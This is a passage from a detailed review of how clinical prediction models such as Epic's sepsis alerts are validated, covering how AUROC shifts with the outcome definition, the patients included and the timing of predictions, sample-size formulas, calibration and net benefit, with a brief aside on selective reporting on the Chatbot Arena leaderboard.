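Neither argument explains the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that Version 1 had fixed coefficients. A hospital could therefore adjust when the alert went off but not how the model ranked patients. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the alert already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more.

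A better argument for Epic is that the alert flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. By the Michigan figures, about 870 patients with sepsis did not get timely antibiotics, so the alert identified roughly a fifth of them. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients for every one it identified. Some hospitals might consider that worthwhile, and an AUROC of 0.63 is not enough to decide whether it is.

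A hospital should also compare a new alert with the one it already has. In Colorado, the existing warning score had an AUROC of 0.62, against 0.73 for Epic's model. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports that, in Epic's own analysis, the model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, older criteria based on signs of inflammation. The evidence on patients' outcomes is mixed. Epic pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, while Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found that patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

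### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, the 2016 definition of sepsis that requires organ dysfunction. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1.

Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues, whose team included Singh and another researcher from the Michigan test, measured 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. This time the developer's figure was about right for two systems and too low for the other two. The table gives each system's results at the threshold that caught 60% of cases.

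| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 87% | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The AUROC was higher where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that infections acquired outside the hospital are easier to predict than those that develop during a long and complicated stay. Case mix probably raised the AUROC too. Half of the encounters at MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, so many of its patients were probably at low risk and easy to rank below a patient with sepsis.

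Even so, four in five alerts at MetroHealth were false, because sepsis was rare there. Oregon had a lower AUROC but the smallest share of false alerts, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

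All four health systems had tuned the model on their own earlier patients. The study was therefore closer to a temporal validation at each site than to an external validation of one unchanged model. It does not show how well version 2 would perform without tuning. The only evidence on that comes from Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston that tested the untuned version.

### Counting patients or predictions

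The Tufts result was 0.86 or 0.62, depending on what the researchers counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, so the researchers had to decide how to turn a long series of scores into one measure of performance.

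First they gave each stay a single score. For a patient who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 there were six false alerts for every true one.

Then, at each hour after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

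Scoring whole stays relies on hindsight, because nobody knows during a stay which eight hours will come before sepsis. It also discards false alarms from earlier in the same patient's stay. Most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the usual method overstates how well such models perform.

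However, the lower figure partly reflects a harder task. The hourly method compares patients who are still in hospital at the same point in their stay. By the second day, most low-risk patients have gone home, and those who remain are more alike. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions of version 2, with a four-hour horizon, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. The two teams used different methods at different hospitals, so a hospital needs to know exactly how a "prediction-level" figure was calculated before comparing it with another.

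### One set of predictions, three definitions

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, trained version 2 on its own patients and then ran it on live data without showing the scores to staff. Dutta and colleagues checked the predictions for 198,494 hospital visits in 2024 against three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event (CDC) | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
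| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 (Medicare) | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

The patients and the scores were the same in every row. A developer could truthfully report any of the three AUROCs, and a hospital that saw 0.94 from one company and 0.85 from another might pick the first for no good reason.

The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1, although Mass General Brigham had trained it on Sepsis-3. This may be because SEP-1 requires signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast heart rate, which are easy to read from vital signs. At every threshold, however, a larger share of alerts was correct under Sepsis-3, which classified more than twice as many visits as sepsis as SEP-1 did.

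The Massachusetts results also leave some doubt about how early version 2 can warn doctors. Counting only predictions from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, but a similar restriction for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower it.

### Questions to ask about any developer's figure

A hospital can put the following questions to a developer before comparing the reported figure with anything else.

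1. Which patients did the test include? At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were to the emergency department and ended without admission. Only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis, so most were easy to rank. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89, and a hospital that wants alerts on its wards should ask for that kind of figure.

2. What counted as a correct answer? The hospital needs the exact definition, so that it can count its own cases in the same way. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. IBM publicised agreement with specialists of up to 96% for lung cancer. A Korean study of colon cancer found 49% agreement by a strict definition and 66% by a looser one.

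3. When did the model make the predictions? Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 in two Houston emergency departments. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. The hospital should ask for a figure that uses only predictions from before the first relevant test or treatment.

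4. Did the developer score patients or single predictions, and how far ahead? In Houston, 31% of alerts were correct if sepsis at any time during the stay counted, but only 8% if it had to begin within six hours. At Michigan, staff who re-evaluated patients at every alert would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

5. Whom did the test leave out? Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. They made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those cases count as missed, the sensitivity of 60% falls to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

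6. What threshold did the developer use, and how many alerts did it produce? A score of 60 from version 2 does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital like Emory that copied Michigan's threshold of 14 would get far more alerts than it needed for 60% sensitivity, while Michigan would miss many more cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

7. How many versions and test sites did the developer try? Suppose a model's AUROC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05. A developer who tests it at five hospitals and publishes only the best result will overstate the average by about 0.06.

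8. Who ran the test, and can anyone else check it? Wong and colleagues give a video call with two Epic employees as their source for the figure of 0.83 to 0.86. Studies by a tool's own authors also tend to report better results in other fields, such as violence risk assessment. But a developer's involvement need not inflate a result, since an Epic employee was a co-author of the Colorado study, which found an AUROC below the company's own range.

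The last question should also cover whether staff could see the alerts during the test. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only after a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help turn the patient into a case that the alert appears to have predicted. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff did see the alerts, but the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level, so the effect was probably small. The tests at Tufts and Mass General Brigham avoided this problem because staff could not see the scores.

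A hospital with time for only a few of these questions should start with the time of prediction, the unit and the patients. With the same model and hospital, changing the time of prediction moved the AUROC by 0.25 at Michigan, even with predictions made after treatment began still included. Changing the unit moved it by 0.24 at Tufts, and changing the choice of patients moved it by 0.14 at Mass General Brigham. All three differences are much larger than the typical loss of about 0.05 at a new hospital. A developer's 0.85 and a hospital's 0.75 may therefore describe the same performance, so the hospital should recalculate its own figure by the developer's method before concluding that the model has failed to transfer.

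### Selective reporting on leaderboards

Developers of language models can also try many versions and publish the best result. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by ratings based on these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions privately and choose which score to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

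If all 27 versions were equally good and chance alone made their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one would score about 20 points too high on average. On the usual rating scale, a 20-point lead means that people prefer a model in only about 53 of 100 comparisons, but it can move the model up several places when the leading models have similar ratings.

Fresh votes for the chosen version would remove the part of the lead that came from luck, as testing on new patients does for a clinical model tuned against its test set. They would not help if a company had tuned its model to the tastes of the site's visitors. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights had received less than a third between them. In their experiments, training on such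 data greatly improved results on similar questions. That improvement is real for the site's visitors but may not carry over to people who use a model for other work. A buyer therefore needs to know how many versions a company tested and whether it trained on data from the same source as the test.

### What US developers must disclose

US hospitals now have a right to some of this information. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a prediction tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. The rule does not set a minimum level of performance. Developers have a strong reason to comply because hospitals rely on certified software to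 take part in some Medicare programmes.

That requirement is about to end. On October 26, 2026, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes it. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes this as the end of AI "model cards". ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) justifies the rule as a whole as a way to reduce the burden on developers and healthcare providers and to support innovation. The $1.55 billion in savings is also for the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show how much disclosure about prediction tools cost.

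The rule takes effect on December 27, 2026, with some parts following on January 1, 2027. It narrows a December 2025 proposal, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, but it keeps the proposed cut to disclosure.

Developers can still share the same information voluntarily after the change. Epic already lets customers see full details of how it developed version 2, according to Dutta and colleagues. The change will probably hurt small hospitals more, because they have less bargaining power and fewer staff to run their own tests. They can still refuse to buy a model unless the developer answers the eight questions and allows them to test it on their own patients and publish the results.

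## How to design an external validation

A hospital that runs its own test can choose the patients, the outcome and the time of prediction to match how it would use the model. It should make these choices, and most of the others below, before anyone compares predictions with outcomes.

### Fix the population and the decision

In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) define targeted validation as estimating how well a model performs in its intended population and setting. Their example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in patients who come to an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from one hospital in Manchester and tested it at other hospitals there. That test is relevant to a Manchester hospital that wants to use the model, but a London hospital needs a new test.

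The validation plan should name the decision that the model will support. For a sepsis alert, it might be whether a nurse should examine an adult ward patient who has not yet had antibiotics or a blood culture. That decision determines which patients and predictions belong in the test, and those choices alone changed the AUROC of the Epic models by 0.14 to 0.25.

The risk threshold depends on the clinical decision it is used for. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds between 5% and 40% for choosing more extensive ovarian surgery. Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity in their data. Van Calster and colleagues reject this method because it weights the two equally, which is almost never right in medicine.

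If a hospital builds a model from its own records for its own patients, the model may at first need only a thorough internal validation, not an external one, provided that the dataset is large and the developers correct for overfitting. Sperrin and colleagues add that there is always a gap in time between the data and the model's use, because staff use a model on patients who arrive after the data were collected.

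### Freeze the model and the plan

Freezing a model means keeping everything that affects its output unchanged, including the coefficients, the units of each input, the software version and the treatment of missing values. If the developers specify how to fill in a missing blood test, the validation should use their method. Most developers do not, so Riley and colleagues suggest testing several plausible methods. Researchers should list these methods in advance and say which will produce the main result.

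Evaluators should also check for data leakage. In an example from Riley and colleagues, surgeons use a model before an operation to predict whether a patient will die within 28 days, so a test of the model can't include measurements taken during the operation.

The analysis plan should define the outcome, the exclusions, the sites, the sample size and the measures. It should also state what result would lead the hospital to reject the model, such as an AUROC below 0.75 or a negative net benefit (explained below) at a threshold of 10%. Without such a plan, researchers who get a poor result can drop a site or change the definition of a case until the result improves. If they adjust the model after seeing the results, they need to test the new version on new patients.

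### Choose the sites

Riley and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, a model's performance in patients similar to those in the development data, from transportability, its performance in different patients. A poor result at a similar site suggests overfitting, repeated tuning or a mistake in the data, because differences between patients are unlikely to explain the drop. A good result at a very different site is stronger evidence that the model will work widely, but a poor result there is harder to explain because the patients, equipment and standard of care may all differ.

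De Winkel and colleagues' study of patients with burst aneurysms contains both kinds of site. Patients from a group of trials of the drug tirilazad were quite distinct from the rest (a membership model had an AUROC of 0.82), but the prediction model still had an AUROC of 0.76 for them. Patients from Leeds were less distinct (membership AUROC 0.69), yet the prediction model's AUROC was only 0.66. Leeds had 117 patients and the confidence interval for that AUROC ran from 0.52 to 0.79, so the low result could be due to chance.

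A change in the level of care can matter more than distance. The Wells score, which doctors use to judge whether a patient has a blood clot in the leg, was developed with hospital outpatients. Among those it rated low risk, 3% had a clot. Riley and colleagues describe a later test in general practice, where the figure was 12%. A family doctor who relied on the score to rule out a clot would have missed four times as many as the original figure suggested. Developers who want a model to work in both hospitals and general practice have to test it in both settings.

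Researchers often choose a dataset because it is easy to get, as the heavy use of MIMIC suggests. Even a large dataset can be a poor match for the intended patients. UK Biobank, a British research database, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so researchers cannot use it to test how a model performs in anyone older or younger.

Several sites are better than one large site, even with the same total number of patients. Suppose a model's true AUROC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ, and researchers test it at k hospitals of equal size. The standard error of the estimated average is

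SE = √(τ²/k + v),

where v is the variance due to chance in which patients happen to be in the test. It depends on the total number of patients and hardly at all on how they are divided between hospitals. Let τ be 0.05, and let v be 0.01², which is realistic for about 10,000 patients.

- With one hospital, the standard error is √(0.0025 + 0.0001) = 0.051.
- With ten hospitals, it is √(0.00025 + 0.0001) = 0.019.

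A million patients from one hospital would still leave a standard error of 0.05. Researchers also could not estimate τ from one hospital, so they could not calculate a prediction interval for the next site. But with ten hospitals, each contributes only 1,000 patients, so its own AUROC is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction. A hospital that wants a precise estimate of its own AUROC needs a larger sample of its own patients.

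When the target hospital has no usable records, Sperrin and colleagues recommend testing the model elsewhere and describing the "validation gap", the differences between the test patients and the patients the model is for. Reweighting the test patients can correct for some of the measured differences. Even with good records, a silent trial is needed to check whether the model will receive correct data in daily use.

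### Internal-external cross-validation

If developers with data from several hospitals set some hospitals aside for testing, they lose data that could have improved the model, and the result depends on which hospitals they set aside. Internal-external cross-validation avoids both problems by leaving out each hospital in turn for testing.

1. Write down the whole procedure for building the model, including how to choose inputs, fill in missing values and tune settings.
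2. Apply the procedure to the data from all k hospitals. This gives the final model.
3. Remove hospital 1, and apply the same procedure from the beginning to the other k − 1 hospitals.
4. Use the resulting temporary model to predict outcomes at hospital 1, and record its discrimination and calibration there.
5. Put hospital 1 back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the others.
6. Combine the k results in a random-effects meta-analysis.
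7. Publish the final model with the results for every hospital, and discard the temporary models.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If developers tune the settings once on all the data, the hospital they leave out has already influenced the model. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* (2026) avoided this by tuning again in every round. It divided Norwegian patients into five groups, one for each of the four public health regions and one for private hospitals.

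The ISARIC 4C Deterioration model, a relative of the 4C Mortality Score, predicts whether a patient in hospital with covid-19 will die or need intensive care or help with breathing. Collins and colleagues report that its developers used data from 74,944 patients in nine UK regions, with at least 3,066 in each. The AUROC was reassuringly similar across regions, between 0.75 and 0.77 in all nine.

But all nine regions were in Britain, and the data came from one period. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* notes that leaving out each centre in turn does not guarantee that a model will work in kinds of care or populations missing from the dataset. The results therefore cannot show how the model would do in Brazil, for example. They also cannot show how it would do after vaccination, which is why Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*,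 call for a new validation.

The method also tests the building procedure instead of the final model, since each round produces a slightly different model. This matters little with 20 hospitals but more with three, where each temporary model lacks about a third of the data. Another weakness, according to De Winkel and colleagues, is that the developers usually run the test themselves. The developers have also cleaned the data from all the hospitals in the same way, so the left-out hospital may pose fewer problems than a real new one. Internal-external cross-validation is a good replacement for a single random split, but a hospital outside the dataset still needs local validation.

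### Set the sample size

Many validations are too small. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, cite a review in which 79% of published validations of covid-19 models had fewer than 100 events. (An event is a patient who has the outcome.)

The simplest calculation concerns the observed-to-expected ratio, O/E, which is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number that the model predicted. A ratio of 1 is ideal. Its logarithm has a standard error of approximately

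SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − p)/(np)),

where p is the outcome frequency and n is the number of patients. Rearranging gives n = (1 − p)/(p · SE²). Suppose 5% of patients have the outcome.

1. Choose the precision. If the true ratio is 1, a standard error of 0.11 gives a 95% confidence interval from exp(−1.96 × 0.11) to exp(1.96 × 0.11), or 0.81 to 1.24.
2. Calculate the number of patients: 0.95/(0.05 × 0.0121) is about 1,570.
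3. Multiply by 0.05 to get the number of events, about 79.

If the model predicts an average risk of 5%, this test could show that the true average is probably between 4% and 6.2%. That may be precise enough for a rare outcome. If 43% of patients had the outcome, the same standard error would require only 110 patients, but the interval would run from 35% to 53%, which is too wide for most purposes. Researchers should therefore decide how large an error in the risk would matter to doctors and choose the standard error accordingly.

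The AUROC needs its own calculation. Software used to find the sample size by trying one number after another, because statisticians thought that nobody could rearrange the usual formula for the standard error. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, rearranged it with the help of algebra software and language models. For an expected AUROC of C, the answer is

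n = (Aδ + √(A²δ² + 16A(1 − δ)))/4,

where A = C(1 − C)/(SE² · p(1 − p)) and δ = (1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C). The new formula gives the same sample sizes as the old search. Its speed hardly matters for a single study, but anyone can now do the calculation in a spreadsheet.

With the same outcome frequency of 5% and an expected AUROC of 0.80, a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires a standard error of 0.0255, so A is about 5,176 and δ is 0.611. The formula gives 1,583 patients, again with 79 events. The two requirements agree here by coincidence. If the expected AUROC were 0.70, the hospital would need more patients for the AUROC but the same number for O/E.

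An older rule is to include at least 100 events, and preferably 200. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) provides some evidence for it from tests of six published models on many samples drawn from a large dataset. In the 5% example, 100 events would be more than enough for both O/E and AUROC. However, the rule often gives too few events for the calibration slope. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) simulated tests of a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg. With about 100 events, the confidence interval was on average only 0.09 wide for the AUROC but 0.46 wide for the slope, so a true slope of 1 could easily have been estimated as 0.8 or 1.2. With 200 events, the interval for the slope was still 0.33 wide.

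Riley, Snell and colleagues therefore recommend a separate calculation for each measure and using the largest answer. Here are their results for a new test of the 4C Deterioration model, with an outcome frequency of 43%. (Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by the outcome frequency.)

| Measure | Width of 95% confidence interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
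| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit, threshold 10% | 0.2 | 38 | 16 |
| Standardised net benefit, threshold 30% | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study needs 949 patients, or 999 if 5% of them will have missing data. To see how much results vary at this sample size, Riley, Snell and colleagues simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model at several sample sizes. With 949 patients, the observed risk at most levels of predicted risk varied between studies by 5 to 15 percentage points. With 100 events, it varied by 20 to 25 points, so a single study could have made the model look badly calibrated. More than doubling the sample to 2,137 patients narrowed the range only slightly, to between 5 and 10 points.

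A tailored calculation can still give too small a sample size if its inputs are wrong. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts serious damage to the heart's arteries in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The researchers calculated that they needed 330 patients with 33 events, and they had 443 with 43. But the AUROC was 0.69 with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.77, so the model could be poor or fairly good. Shah and colleagues' formula gives a sample size of about 1,200 patients for an interval 0.1 wide. The inputs were also inconsistent, because the researchers assumed an average predicted risk of about 46% although only 9.7% of the children had the outcome. Riley, Snell and colleagues say that these two figures must match.

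These sample sizes apply separately to each result that researchers want to report precisely. If ten hospitals each want to know their own O/E as precisely as in the 5% example, they need about 15,700 patients in total.

### Choose the measures

Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 performance measures and recommended four items for every validation: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. They warn that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because the AUROC does not account for the consequences of errors.

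A calibration plot has predicted risk on one axis and observed frequency on the other, with a smooth curve through the data. Two numbers help to summarise it. Researchers fit the equation

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

to the new patients. The calibration slope is b, ideally 1. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and it is ideally 0. A negative intercept means that the predicted risks are too high overall.

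Riley and colleagues show why neither number is enough alone. They tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. O/E was 1.01, almost perfect, but the slope was only 0.72 because the model overestimated risks above 20%. Dividing patients into ten equal groups, as many papers do, would have hidden most of the error, because nine of the groups had predicted risks below 20%. A second model, which predicts breast cancer recurrence, had a reasonable slope of 1.10 but an O/E of 1.27, meaning 27% more women had a recurrence than it predicted.

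Whether such errors matter depends on the decision. The heart-attack model was well calibrated for predicted risks between 5% and 10%, where Riley and colleagues expect doctors to set their thresholds. A patient would probably get the same treatment at a risk of 40% as at 60%.

Net benefit combines these considerations in one number. At a risk threshold of t, it is

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

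where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. A useful model must do better than that, and better than treating everybody.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in three groups and treats anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. One version of a model predicts each group's risk correctly, and another predicts three times the true risk.

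| Group | Patients | Events | True risk | Correct version | Tripled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Medium risk | 400 | 20 | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Low risk | 500 | 5 | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Both versions rank the patients identically, so both have an AUROC of 0.77. But they lead to different treatment.

- The correct version selects only the high-risk group, with 20 true positives and 80 false positives. Its net benefit is 0.020 − 0.080/9 = 0.011.
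- The tripled version also selects the medium-risk group, which brings the totals to 40 true positives and 460 false positives. Its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.460/9 = −0.011.

The hospital would do better to treat nobody than to use the version with tripled predictions. The correct version is as useful as finding 11 extra cases per 1,000 patients without any false alarms. Dividing the tripled predictions by three would restore all of that benefit, so a hospital that saw only the negative result might discard a model it could easily repair.

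*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to check such results. Net benefit is positive exactly when the positive predictive value is higher than the threshold. The tripled version has a positive predictive value of 40 out of 500, or 8%, which is below the 10% threshold. A model is better than treating everybody exactly when the patients it leaves untreated have an event rate below the threshold. Overestimated risks tend to make a model worse than treating nobody, and underestimated risks tend to make it worse than treating everybody.

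Collins and colleagues describe an independent British test in which the Framingham score, a well-known model of heart disease, was systematically miscalibrated and had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues add that a miscalibrated model can beat both treating everybody and treating nobody and still do much worse than it would after recalibration. A calibration plot is therefore needed even when the net benefit is positive.

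Net benefit is meaningful only if its threshold is sensible, and doctors and patients disagree about thresholds. Researchers therefore usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit across the whole range of plausible thresholds. They should fix this range in advance. The breast cancer model was better than treating every woman only at thresholds above 38%, so it would not help doctors who treat at a risk of 20%. Net benefit also assumes that staff act on every alert and that the treatment works as well as the threshold implies. A validation on old records cannot test either assumption.

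### Report every site

As with the blood-clot model described earlier, average calibration across the 14 cohorts in the study by de Winkel and colleagues was almost perfect, but calibration differed greatly between cohorts.

| Cohort | Patients | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 1.31 |
| Tirilazad trials | 3,552 | 0.76 | −0.38 | 0.91 |
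| Utrecht | 433 | 0.76 | −1.03 | 0.89 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.74 | −0.06 | 0.96 |

In Utrecht, the odds of a poor recovery were only about a third of what the model predicted. At Columbia University, where the AUROC was highest, the odds were about 60% higher than predicted. A doctor in Utrecht who relied on the average would have given many patients a forecast that was far too bleak.

A report should give these figures for each site with confidence intervals, as well as the number of patients and events, the outcome frequency, the dates and how staff measured the outcome. A table of hundreds of sites is unreadable, so Riley and colleagues plot each site's result against its number of events, which also helps readers see which extreme results come from small sites. Results for men and women and for different ethnic groups are worth reporting in the same way, if the groups are large enough.

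TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models, can help authors notice what they have left out, but it cannot make up for a badly chosen dataset. A paper can report every item on the list even if the patients in its dataset do not resemble those the model is meant for.

### When journals demand "an external validation"

Some journals refuse to publish a new model without an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues object that developers can then pick a favourable dataset. In the aneurysm study, four of the 14 cohorts gave a higher AUROC than internal validation did. Developers with access to all 14 could have published any of those four as their external validation and reported no drop in performance.

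Collins and colleagues call the journals' policy "outdated and misinformed". They expect it to lead to tests on small or unrepresentative samples, or on random splits that authors label as external. They would prefer developers to build the model with all their data and test it with internal or internal-external cross-validation. Researchers would then evaluate the model in separate studies, each for a particular population.

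The journals' demand also has merit. Most of the intensive-care models discussed earlier were not tested at another site, and those later studies may never happen. Collins and colleagues themselves say that journals show little interest in publishing validations and that independent researchers gain little from doing them. If journals dropped the demand, more models might go untested elsewhere.

A better rule would require developers with data from several sites to report internal-external results for all of them, so that they can't pick a favourable site. Anyone who reports a separate external validation would have to name the target population, explain why the dataset represents it, and list every other dataset on which they tried the model. Registering a plan before the analysis would make that list easier to check. Journals would also need to accept validations based on their design,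 whatever the result, and require developers to share their models so that other researchers can validate them.

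## How to test and monitor a model where it is used

Most researchers agree that a hospital should test a model on site before using it, even if the model did well elsewhere. They disagree about whether tests at other hospitals are worth running first.

### The dispute over external validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the final test. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals. Software companies already monitor and update their models this way.

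They argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they represent the patients a model is for. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital delivers care, which differs from place to place. They would question how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its output, which a test on old records cannot measure. A longer version of the article, *All models are local* (2023), adds that external validation "may not even be necessary or critical" to establish that a model is reliable or useful.

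Others consider external validation essential. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, calls it "a primary safety requirement" in high-stakes settings, because a model tested at one hospital may depend on that hospital's scanners or coding habits. Van Calster and colleagues take a middle position. They would find good results from tens of varied locations reassuring, but not a guarantee that the model will work at the next one. They also recommend local validation before a hospital starts using a model.

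Some of the best evidence for training models locally comes from three German hospitals. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (2022) describes models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury that shared one design but were trained separately on each hospital's records. On the day of admission, the average AUROC was 0.83 both on past records and in live use. At discharge, it was 0.948 on past records and 0.942 in live use.

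The researchers then ran the logged live data through the models from the other two hospitals. The average AUROC at discharge fell from 0.942 to 0.863. The AUROC of a kidney-injury model from a heart and diabetes centre fell by 0.205 at a hospital in Stuttgart. Each model was built on data from a single hospital, so a model built on data from many hospitals might have had a smaller drop. Predictions at discharge also come too late to help the patients. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus, the company that makes the models.

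Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on a small scale in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*. They used records of 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals to predict readmission or death within seven days of leaving intensive care. At the university hospital in Amsterdam, the model trained there had an AUROC of 0.765. Models from the other two hospitals scored 0.697 and 0.705, and a model trained on data from both scored only slightly better, at 0.711. Two hospitals may be too few, especially since one does no heart surgery and nearly half of the Amsterdam test patients had undergone it.

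These results are a good argument for training models locally, but not for abandoning external tests, because tests at other hospitals revealed the losses. A hospital also needs a way to choose among hundreds of published models. Dam and colleagues describe local implementation as slow and costly, so no hospital can try every model. In the covid-19 comparison, the 4C Mortality Score was the most dependable of the four models when tested at many sites, although its development score was the lowest.

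External results also make a small local test more informative. Suppose a model's average AUROC elsewhere is 0.77, with a standard deviation between hospitals of τ = 0.05, and a local test gives 0.69 with a standard error of SE. The best estimate for the hospital is a weighted average of the two results, in which the local result has the weight

w = τ²/(τ² + SE²).

With roughly 30 cases in the local test, the standard error (SE) is about 0.05, so the local result gets a weight (w) of 0.5 and the estimate is 0.73. With roughly 180 cases, the SE is about 0.02, w is 0.86 and the estimate is 0.70. So a large hospital can rely mostly on its own data, but a small one benefits much more from other hospitals' results.

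To settle the dispute, researchers could take several dozen models that already have results from many sites, run them at new hospitals, and check whether the earlier external results predicted the new ones better than the developers' own scores did. If so, external tests save hospitals from wasted trials; otherwise, hospitals could skip the external tests. The comparison would have to allow for differences between patients because, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues found, a model may do poorly in an external test mainly because the patients there are unlike those it is meant for.

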